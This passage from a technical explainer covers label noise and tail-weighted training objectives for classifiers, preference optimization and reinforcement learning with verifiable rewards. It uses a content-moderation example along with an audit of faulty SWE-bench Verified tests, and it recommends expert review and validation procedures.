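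Mislabeling only part of a group can be worse. If annotators label 30 of the 50 coded threats "harmless" and 20 "harmful", each half contains on average 15 wrong labels and 10 right ones. Training on half B pulls predictions for the whole group toward "harmless", and the network forgets the correct labels first. A developer who deletes the quickly forgotten comments would remove the remaining evidence that the phrase is a threat.

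Groups with one or two members are hard for a different reason. An isolated threat can still be distinguished from a mislabeled message about practice, because half B contains similar messages about practice. But if the mislabeled message is isolated too, nothing in half B corrects either of them. Maini and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data, where the network forgot mislabeled examples from rare groups at nearly the same rate as correctly labeled rare examples. A group of two is little better, since its members have about an even chance of falling into the same half.

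Maini and colleagues also looked at real photographs of buses from unusual angles. The rarity of the view did not correlate strongly with how late the network learned the image, perhaps because some rare views are easy to recognize. They conclude that rarity alone does not support claims about groups of only a few examples.

Disputed content may have no single right label. Suppose 100 sarcastic insults are similar enough that the model gives them all the same probability of being harmful, and annotators labeled 60 harmful and 40 harmless. The model will predict "harmful" for all 100, so the signals will tend to flag the 40 labeled "harmless". Deleting those 40 leaves only "harmful" labels, and a retrained model's probability will rise from about 60% toward 100%. The data will no longer reflect that people disagree. If the 40 labels came from annotators who understood the context better, the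 deletion also removes the better judgments. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude annotator disagreement from the scope of SEI.

Many methods for noisy labels assume that the classes are about equal in size. According to *CARE* (2026), these methods tend to discard examples from scarce classes, and most detectors can handle either noisy labels or unequal classes but not both. Moderation datasets usually have both noisy labels and unequal classes.

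### What a detector leaves in the tail

The developer needs to know both what share of the mislabeled examples a detector catches and how many rare examples it wrongly flags. The table shows the effect of deleting the flagged comments from the top 250 when the detector catches 90% of the mislabeled ones.

| Rare comments wrongly flagged | Mislabeled left | Rare left | Rare share of what is left | Flags that are right |
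|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 200 | 50 | 20% | – |
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 69% | 97% |
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 50% | 86% |

If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the rare comments, it is still very useful. Before filtering, the tail has four mislabeled comments for every rare one. Afterward, it has more than two rare comments for every mislabeled one. If the detector wrongly flags 60% of the rare comments, the remaining mixture is still better than before, but most of the coded threats are gone. An auditor who checked only the flagged comments in this second case would find that 86% were mislabeled and might approve the detector.

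A detector that flags isolated examples will delete the threats with the least common phrases and keep those that resemble several other comments. If the 20 that remain share one or two phrases, the model may learn those phrases well and miss every threat worded differently, even though the tail loss on the cleaned data looks excellent.

The developer therefore has to measure the detector's error rate on rare comments directly, using comments whose labels experts have confirmed. These comments should be in the training data during the diagnostic run, since the signals depend on how the model learns them. Twenty are enough to tell the two detectors in the table apart. If the detector flags 2 of the 20, its true error rate on such comments is probably between 1% and 32%. If it flags 12, the rate is probably between 36% and 81%, and deleting what it flags would remove many rare comments that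 the tail objective was meant to protect.

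## Training language models on noisy preferences and graders

Developers also train language models on preferences and grades instead of class labels. In a preference dataset, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, so a labeling mistake is a pair in the wrong order. In graded tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the model's answer against an answer key or a set of tests. A wrong key or a faulty test can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. A mislabeled pair or a grading error can look like a hard example, because a good model keeps disagreeing with the label or failing the check.

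### DPO and the correction for flipped pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each response, it compares the probability under the current model with the probability under the model that training started from. The logarithm of the ratio between the two serves as the response's reward. The probability that the model gives to the recorded order is

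p = σ( β · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response] )

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss is −log(p), as in a two-class classifier, and each pair's pull on the model is again proportional to 1 − p.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every pair has the same known probability e, below one half, of being in the wrong order. They replace the loss with

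corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss of the recorded order − e · loss of the reversed order ] / (1 − 2e)

On average over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true order. Suppose a pair has a loss of 0.1 in its true order and 2.35 in reverse, and the flip rate e is 0.1. The corrected loss is −0.18 if the annotator recorded the true order, which happens 90% of the time, and 2.63 if not. The average is 0.1, the same as the loss on the true order.

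Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews on preference pairs, 40% of which they had flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean sentiment score was 0.99 with the correction, the same as for ordinary DPO on clean pairs, while ordinary DPO on the noisy pairs reached 0.88. Their theory implies that, for simple models and a flip rate of e, the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

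But the correction repairs only the average. With e at 0.1, a pair with a loss of 3.0 has a corrected loss of

(0.9 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.8 ≈ 3.37

and a pair with a loss of 0.1 has a corrected loss of

(0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 2.35) / 0.8 ≈ −0.18

The suspect pair still has the highest loss, by a wider margin than before. Like the original loss, the corrected loss always falls as p rises, so both rank the pairs in the same order. CVaR therefore trains on the same pairs with either loss.

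The average still improves because of how the correction changes the gradients. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds the same constant, e/(1 − 2e), to the weight on every pair's gradient. At e = 0.1, the weight rises from 0.95 to 1.075 for the pair with a loss of 3.0, and from 0.095 to 0.22 for the pair with a loss of 0.1. A flipped pair therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction, but this does no harm on average because the correctly recorded pairs also push harder and are in the majority. A tail objective discards most of the correctly recorded pairs, so they no longer compensate for the flipped ones.

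Using the tail's flip rate instead of the whole dataset's does not solve the problem. If 10% of pairs are flipped and α is 20%, flipped pairs can make up half the tail, and the formula then divides by zero. Even at lower rates, the proof requires flips to be independent of the model's predictions, which doesn't hold in the tail because the objective selects pairs whose recorded order the model disagrees with.

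### Objectives that favor or discount hard pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a distributionally robustified DPO, or Dr. DPO. Despite its name, it moves weight away from high losses. Its objective is

−β′ · log( average of exp(−loss / β′) )

which is the tilted loss with a negative tilt of −1/β′. Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, but their formula searches for the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, which is the one with the lowest loss. It is the optimistic problem from robust statistics rather than the pessimistic one that DRO usually solves.

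*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) takes the same optimistic approach so that a classifier can "forget" mislabeled examples. With KL divergence as the distance, its objective has the same exponential form as Dr. DPO's, except that training also adjusts the parameter that corresponds to β′.

To compare the objectives, suppose the moderation company has 10,000 preference pairs with the same losses as its comments: 200 flipped pairs at 3.0, 50 correctly recorded pairs about coded threats at 2.0, and 9,750 ordinary pairs at 0.1. The flip rate is 2%.

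| Share of the total pull | Flipped | Rare | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| DPO with flip correction, e = 2% | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| CVaR on the corrected loss, α = 5% | 73% | 17% | 11% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 98% |

CVaR puts more weight on both the flipped and the rare pairs, and correcting the loss first hardly changes this. Dr. DPO reduces the share of the weight on both kinds of pair. In this example it reduces the share on the flipped pairs more, but only because they have higher losses than the rare ones.

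Wu and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preference pairs in Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on it. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward.

| Preference accuracy (%) | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
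| DPO with flip correction | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was ahead even without added flips, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original dataset contains errors. That is plausible, but discounting pairs on which annotators would disagree could have the same effect. In their evaluation, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 56.7% of the time with no added flips, and 61.7% with 40% of the pairs flipped. More wrong labels should not improve a model, so differences of a few points in this win rate are weak evidence of a better model. All these figures are also averages over the test set, which could hide a loss of accuracy on rare prompts.

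### Whether difficult pairs are mislabeled

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many high-loss preference pairs are labeled correctly but are too difficult for the model. If they are right, discounting high-loss pairs discounts many correct labels along with the flipped ones. To measure difficulty, they split a preference dataset in half, train a model on each half and compute its loss on the other. They repeat this three times with different splits and average the results.

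On two datasets, training only on the easier pairs improved all four models tested. Training on the easiest half of one dataset, UltraFeedback, raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, from 15.1% to 27.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Once the difficult pairs were removed, the order of the remaining pairs made little difference.

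To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues flipped the hardest 40% of pairs in the other dataset, which has a reputation for high quality. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But this test can rule out only the extreme case in which most of the difficult pairs were mislabeled. If 30% of them were in the wrong order, flipping them all would leave 70% in the wrong order.

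A more selective test on UltraFeedback flipped only the pairs that a separate reward model judged to be in the wrong order. The adjusted win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence that wrongly ordered pairs were not the main problem, although the reward model may misjudge the same pairs that are difficult for the language model.

Evidence that the hardest pairs hurt training because models have limited capacity comes from Qwen models of three sizes. The best share of the data to train on, starting with the easiest pairs, rose from about 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to about 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. These estimates are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. If the hardest pairs simply had flipped labels, a larger model should not benefit from more of them. Wrong labels probably matter too, because the difficult pairs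 did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs.

For a tail objective, this adds a problem that clean labels do not solve. Pairs beyond the model's capacity keep their high losses however long training lasts, and giving them extra weight can make the model worse overall. Ranking by excess loss, as DoReMi does for sources of text, would rank such pairs lower if the reference model is about as capable as the model in training. Gao and colleagues' method deletes the hardest half of the pairs, which would remove all 50 pairs about coded threats if they fall in that half. Their models were judged on general prompts, so the results do not show how much worse the models became on rare ones.

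*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends the pairs with the smallest difference in reward between the two responses, on the grounds that the model is uncertain about them and has the most to learn from them. A gap of zero corresponds to a loss of 0.69, and a flipped pair with a loss of 3.0 has a gap of about −2.9. This pair ranks near the bottom if a developer sorts by the gap's absolute value, smallest first, but near the top if they sort from the most negative gap upward.

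### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to a problem, an automatic grader gives each answer a reward (usually 1 or 0), and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and weights each one by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

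Normalizing rewards by the mean and standard deviation of each group of answers gives rare successes a large weight. If 8 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has a weight of 1. If only one passes, its weight is about 3.9. On a hard problem with a correct answer key, this helps the model learn from an unusual success. But if the correct answer is 21 and the key lists 12, the same rule rewards the one attempt that swapped the digits and slightly discourages the 15 that were right. When no answer passes, all the weights are zero, so a test that rejects every answer wastes computation but doesn't train the model toward wrong answers.

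Sampling that favors hard problems increases the effect of faulty graders on training over time. Suppose 5% of problems have faulty graders that reject 98% of answers, and the developer samples problems in proportion to their failure rate.

| Pass rate on problems with sound graders | Share of samples with faulty graders |
|---|---|
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

As the model improves, the valid problems drop out of the sample and the faulty ones stay. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect by comparing uniform sampling with sampling by difficulty on the same wrong rewards. Existing experiments test how much wrong rewards harm training and whether a better algorithm can prevent that harm.

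The results disagree. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added errors to the rewards at random, so that 10% of wrong answers passed and 20% of correct answers failed. It then applied a correction much like the one for flipped preferences:

corrected reward = (observed reward − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

The correction counts a pass as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, so that rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Both this correction and a variant called PGFC, which uses only the 20% rate at which correct answers fail, gave better average results on six mathematics benchmarks than training without a correction, and came close to the results with clean rewards.

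*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested PGFC and four other modifications of GRPO on training data with confirmed label errors. At a 50% noise rate, none scored higher than plain GRPO, and training on clean data gave clearly better results. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

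The higher noise rate may explain part of the difference, but the kind of error probably also matters. In the 2025 experiment, each answer had an independent chance of getting a wrong reward, so a correct answer that failed once would usually pass the next time. But when a problem's answer key is wrong, correct answers always fail and one particular wrong answer always passes. A correction based on average error rates cannot reverse this.

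*Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks whether learning collapses beyond some noise level. For independent errors, a simple calculation suggests that training favors wrong answers once the two error rates add up to more than 1. The average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 minus the sum of the two rates, a difference of 0.7 in the 2025 experiment. With wrong answer keys, the difference is negative on the affected problems, however low the overall noise rate is. *Rate or Fate?* considers noisy rewards an especially severe problem in programming, where test suites are incomplete and many different programs can be correct.

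Existing methods for noisy labels do not transfer easily to these tasks. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), estimating how often each class is mislabeled as another makes little sense when a wrong answer can be anything, and examples with small losses are not necessarily the useful ones. A developer can look for problems on which most of the model's answers agree with each other but not with the answer key. The key may be wrong, but the model may also be repeating the same mistake, in which case it should learn from the problem.

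### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Many faulty graders can accumulate among hard problems, as the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. It contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

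- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

If a developer trained a model on such problems, the reward would often depend on guessing or remembering hidden details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used its memory of a software release to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify.

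SWE-bench Verified is a test set, so the audit does not measure errors in any training set. OpenAI also did not audit the other 362 problems in the same way. The overall fault rate would be 16.4% if the 82 faulty problems were the only ones, and 59.4% if the other problems were faulty as often as the audited ones. In the second case, hard problems would be no worse than easy ones. The audit therefore shows that the tail is noisy, but not how much noisier it is than the rest.

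Tests that reject correct programs are still likely to be overrepresented among the problems that models fail, because they make a problem look hard. An audit of those failures will usually miss tests that accept incorrect programs, since these make a problem look easy. In training, such tests would reward wrong answers on problems to which a tail objective gives little weight.

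## Sending disputed examples to experts and choosing the final model

A developer can use losses, neighbor votes and training signals to estimate the probability q that a particular label is wrong, but not to establish it for certain. Given q, the developer can keep the example, drop it or pay an expert to review it. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### When to keep, drop or review

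| Action | Expected cost | Cost at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | q × harm of training on a wrong label | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Drop | (1 − q) × harm of losing a true rare case | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Review | The expert's time | 1 |

The last column uses illustrative harms of 5 for keeping a wrong label and 50 for deleting a correctly labeled comment, and a review cost of 1. In the second version of the moderation example, 200 of the 250 comments with the highest losses are mislabeled, so q is 0.8 for each comment if the developer knows nothing else. Reviewing all 250 would cost 250 units, while keeping them would do 1,000 units of harm and deleting them 2,500. Review is the best choice for any q between 0.2 and 0.98. Without an expert, the developer should keep a comment until q passes 0.91, because losing a coded threat does ten times as much harm as keeping a wrong label.

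A good detector changes q but may not change the decision. With the better of the two detectors compared earlier, q is 97% for a flagged comment and 31% for an unflagged one, and review still costs the least for both. When the budget is too small to review every comment, the most suspicious labels are not always the best ones to review. Review saves the most where keeping and dropping cost the same, which is at q = 91% in this example. Above that, dropping costs less as q rises, so review saves less.

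The rule assumes that experts are always right. An expert who errs either keeps a wrong label or discards a right one. If experts misjudge a share e of the comments, the cost of review at q = 0.8 rises to 1 + 14e, and keeping the comment without review costs less once e exceeds about 21%.

### Auditing the tail and auditing at random

If the company reviews 250 comments drawn at random, it will find about 5 wrong labels and 1 rare harmful comment. If it instead reviews the 250 comments with the highest losses, it will find 200 wrong labels and 50 rare harmful comments.

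But an audit of the tail misses every wrong label that the model also predicts. Suppose 50 of the 9,750 ordinary-looking comments are coded threats that annotators labeled "harmless". The model gives such comments an 86.5% probability of being harmless, so the loss on each wrong label is only about 0.15. In real data, these comments would be hard to pick out from thousands of others. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

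A small random audit outside the tail helps fill this gap. If experts check 300 of the other 9,750 comments and find no mistakes, the error rate there is probably below 1%, or about 98 comments. That limit is still high enough to include all 50 hidden threats, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about a fifth of the time. Experts should therefore also search the low-loss comments for phrases from threats they have confirmed.

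The random audit also improves the estimate of the noise rate. A result of 5 mistakes in 250 random comments is compatible with a rate of 0.7% to 4.6%. Finding 200 mistakes in the tail and none in the 300 comments checked outside it narrows the range to about 2–3%. This range is a starting point for the trimmed fraction ε, but ε should reflect only the labels that are still wrong. Once experts have corrected the 200 mistakes, DORO with ε at 2% would set aside all 50 rare comments and 150 ordinary ones.

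Another option is to give every example some chance of review. *ACT as Human* (2025) estimates the probability that each machine-made label is wrong, then samples labels for human review according to that probability within a fixed budget. If each comment outside the tail has a 2% chance of review, each mistake found among those comments represents about 50 mistakes.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses expert labels where a model is most uncertain and guarantees, with high probability, that the average labeling error stays below a chosen limit. A limit of 0.5% would allow all 50 coded threats in the moderation data to be mislabeled. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which covers cell-type labeling, also considers the error rate within each true class, because some rare classes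 are clinically important.

### Active label cleaning

In a large dataset, experts cannot read the whole tail, so the order of review matters. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank examples by

score = loss on the recorded label − entropy of the model's prediction

High entropy suggests people will disagree about the example and it will need several reviews. Subtracting the entropy puts clear mistakes first. Annotators take turns labeling the top example until one label has a majority, then move on to the next example. The developer can update the model with the corrected labels along the way.

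Bernhardt and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real human labels. One dataset, CIFAR10H, has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, so a simulated review could draw one of these. The other contains 26,684 chest X-rays with labels that radiologists checked. About 15% of the starting labels were wrong for the photographs and 13% for the X-rays. To get 90% of the labels right, reviewing in random order took 2.5 times as many reviews as following the ranking on the photographs and 3 times as many on the X-rays.

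With 30% of the labels wrong, relabeling about a third of 5,000 training photographs also raised a standard network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. Using a better ranking model, pretrained without labels, raised it to 70.9%. The same network reached 73.6% when trained on clean labels.

In a two-class task such as moderation, subtracting the entropy hardly matters. If p is the probability of the recorded label, the score equals

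(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p)

This score always falls as p rises toward 50%, so ranking by it puts all the comments whose labels the model disagrees with in the same order as ranking by loss. The mislabeled comments score 2.8 and the rare harmful ones 1.6. The unchanged order may be why Bernhardt and colleagues saw a smaller effect from the entropy term on the X-rays, which also have two classes.

With a budget of 200 reviews, the experts would see every mislabeled comment and none of the rare ones. This is a good result as long as the developer keeps the 50 unreviewed comments, because their labels are correct and mislabeled comments no longer displace them from the tail.

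The simulation assumes that most reviewers are right about most examples. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can miss consistent mistakes, and that random selection may work better if most labels in a dataset are wrong.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a separate threshold for each class:

1. Predict every example's class probabilities with a model that did not train on that example.
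2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples with that label. This average is the threshold.
3. Count an example as mislabeled if its probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Scale the counts to the size of each class to estimate how many labels are wrong, and remove or review that many of the most suspicious ones.

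The thresholds account for a model being more confident about one class than another. In the moderation example, the model gives comments labeled "harmless" an average probability of about 90.5% of being harmless, and this average becomes the threshold. A message about practice that was wrongly labeled "harmful" has a 95% probability of being harmless, so the method flags it. A coded threat has an 86.5% probability, so the method doesn't flag it. If the losses were reversed, the method would flag the threats and miss the mislabeled messages.

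Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators who recognize ordinary insults but miss coded threats violate that assumption.

Many of the labels that confident learning flags are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten datasets and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. The correctly labeled examples that the method flagged included a photo of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit, a rare kind of example that deletion would remove. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that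 the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognized.

Newer detectors can outperform confident learning. In Li and colleagues' comparison on chest X-rays, confident learning reached an F1 of 68.9%, about 15 points below their signed entropy integral. On skin lesions with 10% random noise, confident learning scored 34.2% and the signed entropy integral scored 50.4%.

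### A language model as the first reviewer

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide what people should check in two datasets that pair English sentences with first-order logic formulas. Two reviewers with mathematical training found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries and 42 of 100 MALLS entries.

Brunello and colleagues then had a language model judge each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and propose a replacement unless it judged the formula right. In a simulation, a reviewer checked the uncertain cases first, then the ones judged wrong. Accuracy reached 90% after the reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. A reviewer who checked formulas in random order, without the model's replacements, had to check 76% of each dataset to reach the same accuracy.

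Much of the saving must come from the replacements, since correcting 5% of the formulas cannot fix a dataset in which 42% are wrong. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake. The model judged about half of the formulas to be correct, and more than 97% of those were, but Brunello and colleagues warn that training only on this half may leave out the hardest cases.

The approach relies on the model rarely rejecting correct formulas, and the paper recommends checking this on a small calibration set for each new dataset or model. For the moderation company, that set should include confirmed coded threats, because a language model that does not know the slang would reject the correct labels for those threats.

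### When experts disagree

In the study of ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues counted 725 labels as wrong in IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative. Most workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and no answer had a majority for the other 552. Even trained reviewers disagree. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers initially differed on whether the formula was correct in 9% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries. They judged 51% of the MALLS sentences ambiguous.

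More reviews help only if reviewers make independent mistakes. If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of error, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert again can work about as well as asking several, assuming errors are rare and independent. That assumption is plausible for misclicks. But an annotator who does not know the slang in an example will give the same wrong answer every time, and four such annotators will outvote one who does.

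The developer should therefore ask reviewers for their reasons. If the reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a comment, the developer should send it to someone who has that knowledge, however the reviewers voted. If they interpret the labeling rules differently, the company needs to clarify the rules and review similar comments again. If they understand both the comment and the rules and still disagree, the developer should record the disagreement in the dataset.

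One way to do so is to train on the shares of the votes. If three of five experts call a sarcastic insult harmful, the target becomes 60% instead of 100%. The lowest achievable loss on that target is its entropy:

−0.6 · log(0.6) − 0.4 · log(0.4) ≈ 0.67

A tail objective should therefore rank this comment by its excess loss, which is zero once the model predicts 60%. But five votes give only a rough estimate of the shares, so the method suits comments that have many votes or belong to a large set of similar comments.

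Disagreement also makes it harder to choose which examples to review. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) examines the risk that the examples a model is least sure about get the least reliable labels. Its experiments cover only three small tabular datasets and one simple kind of model. It recommends comparing targeted selection with random selection at every budget and measuring the errors in the labels actually collected. For uncertain examples with unreliable labels, it suggests labeling them repeatedly or sending them to an expert.

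### Mistakes in the validation set

Wrong validation labels affect every comparison between models. If a group has 40 validation examples and 4 have wrong labels, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes scores 100% but is right about only 36 examples, so worst-group accuracy would rank the worse model higher.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that label noise can reverse the ranking of two models when 40% of the labels are noisy and the noise depends on the image. One model had 69.9% accuracy on the true labels and the other 65.8%, but on the noisy labels they scored 45.9% and 46.5%. Relabeling the most suspicious 10% of the validation set put the better model ahead by less than 0.1 points, and relabeling 20% put it ahead by 0.6. When the errors were random, the same model led before and after cleaning. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation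 data to an acceptable level before spending the remaining budget on training data.

Errors can also make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. The language model Gemma 4 led GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points (50.9% to 48.4%) on the original FOLIO formulas and by 12.7 points on the corrected ones.

For small groups, experts should relabel every validation example, including those that look correct. If they check only the labels that differ from one model's predictions, they will miss the wrong labels that match its predictions, and the corrections will favor that model over the others. Three independent reviews for each of 40 comments add up to only 120 reviews. The experts also need to look for group members among comments labeled "harmless", because a group built from the recorded labels leaves out the threats that annotators missed.

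Even with perfect labels, 40 examples give an imprecise score. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is almost 5 points. If the developer compares 25 models with this same true accuracy and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 98% on average. Because the winning score is too optimistic, the developer has to estimate the chosen model's accuracy on examples that weren't used to choose it.

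### Choosing a model without group labels

The DORO results reported earlier come from models chosen with group-labeled validation data. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues also chose models using three rules that need no group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
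| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

When the final model is chosen without group labels, the 18-point advantage of CVaR-DORO over average-loss training disappears, and both forms of chi-squared DRO do much worse than average-loss training. CVaR-DORO still benefits from group labels in this comparison, because its α and ε came from a search that used them.

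Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR fails because CVaR is only an upper limit on the worst group's loss, so a model with a lower CVaR can still have a higher loss on the worst group. Zhai and colleagues add that no rule without group labels can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy, because for any such rule, the groups can be defined so that its choice is no better. A developer therefore has to assume something about the groups or collect some group labels.

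Zhai and colleagues also cite Minmax and Greedy-Minmax, two selection methods that Michel and colleagues proposed in 2021, but both still performed far below selection with group labels. Later training methods have reduced the need for group labels in the training set, in some cases by inferring groups from a small labeled set. But Jo and colleagues acknowledge that POTER, from 2026, still needs a validation set with clean labels and known groups.

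Without group labels, accuracy on whichever class has the lower accuracy is a reasonable fallback. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are harmful and 50 of those are coded threats. Missing all 50 lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points but lowers accuracy on harmful comments by 5 points. This measure still fails if a small gain on ordinary insults outweighs the loss on threats.

A better option is to label the groups only in the validation set. Coded threats make up 0.5% of all comments, so finding 40 at random would mean reading about 8,000 comments. Experts will therefore have to search for known phrases or ask users who receive such threats. They should not rely only on comments that one model got wrong, because that model would score close to zero on them and almost any other model would look better.

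### A procedure from audit to final check

1. Set aside validation and test data. Have experts relabel every example in the small groups that matter and record its group.
2. Compute each training example's loss with a model that did not train on it. Audit 100 examples from the tail and about 300 from outside it.
3. Estimate q and the three costs, then keep, drop or review the high-loss examples. If q is uncertain and no expert is available, keep the example unless losing a rare case would do little harm.
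4. Send disputed examples to people with the relevant knowledge, and record vote shares where informed reviewers still disagree.
5. Recompute the losses on the corrected labels and estimate the remaining noise rate. Use it to choose a range of values for ε, including zero.
6. Train an average-loss model and several tail-objective models on the same corrected data. Compare their worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and repeat the best runs with different random seeds.
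7. Test the chosen model and the average-loss model once on the test data. Have an expert read the chosen model's errors in the worst group, and use the average-loss model if the tail objective has not clearly improved that group.
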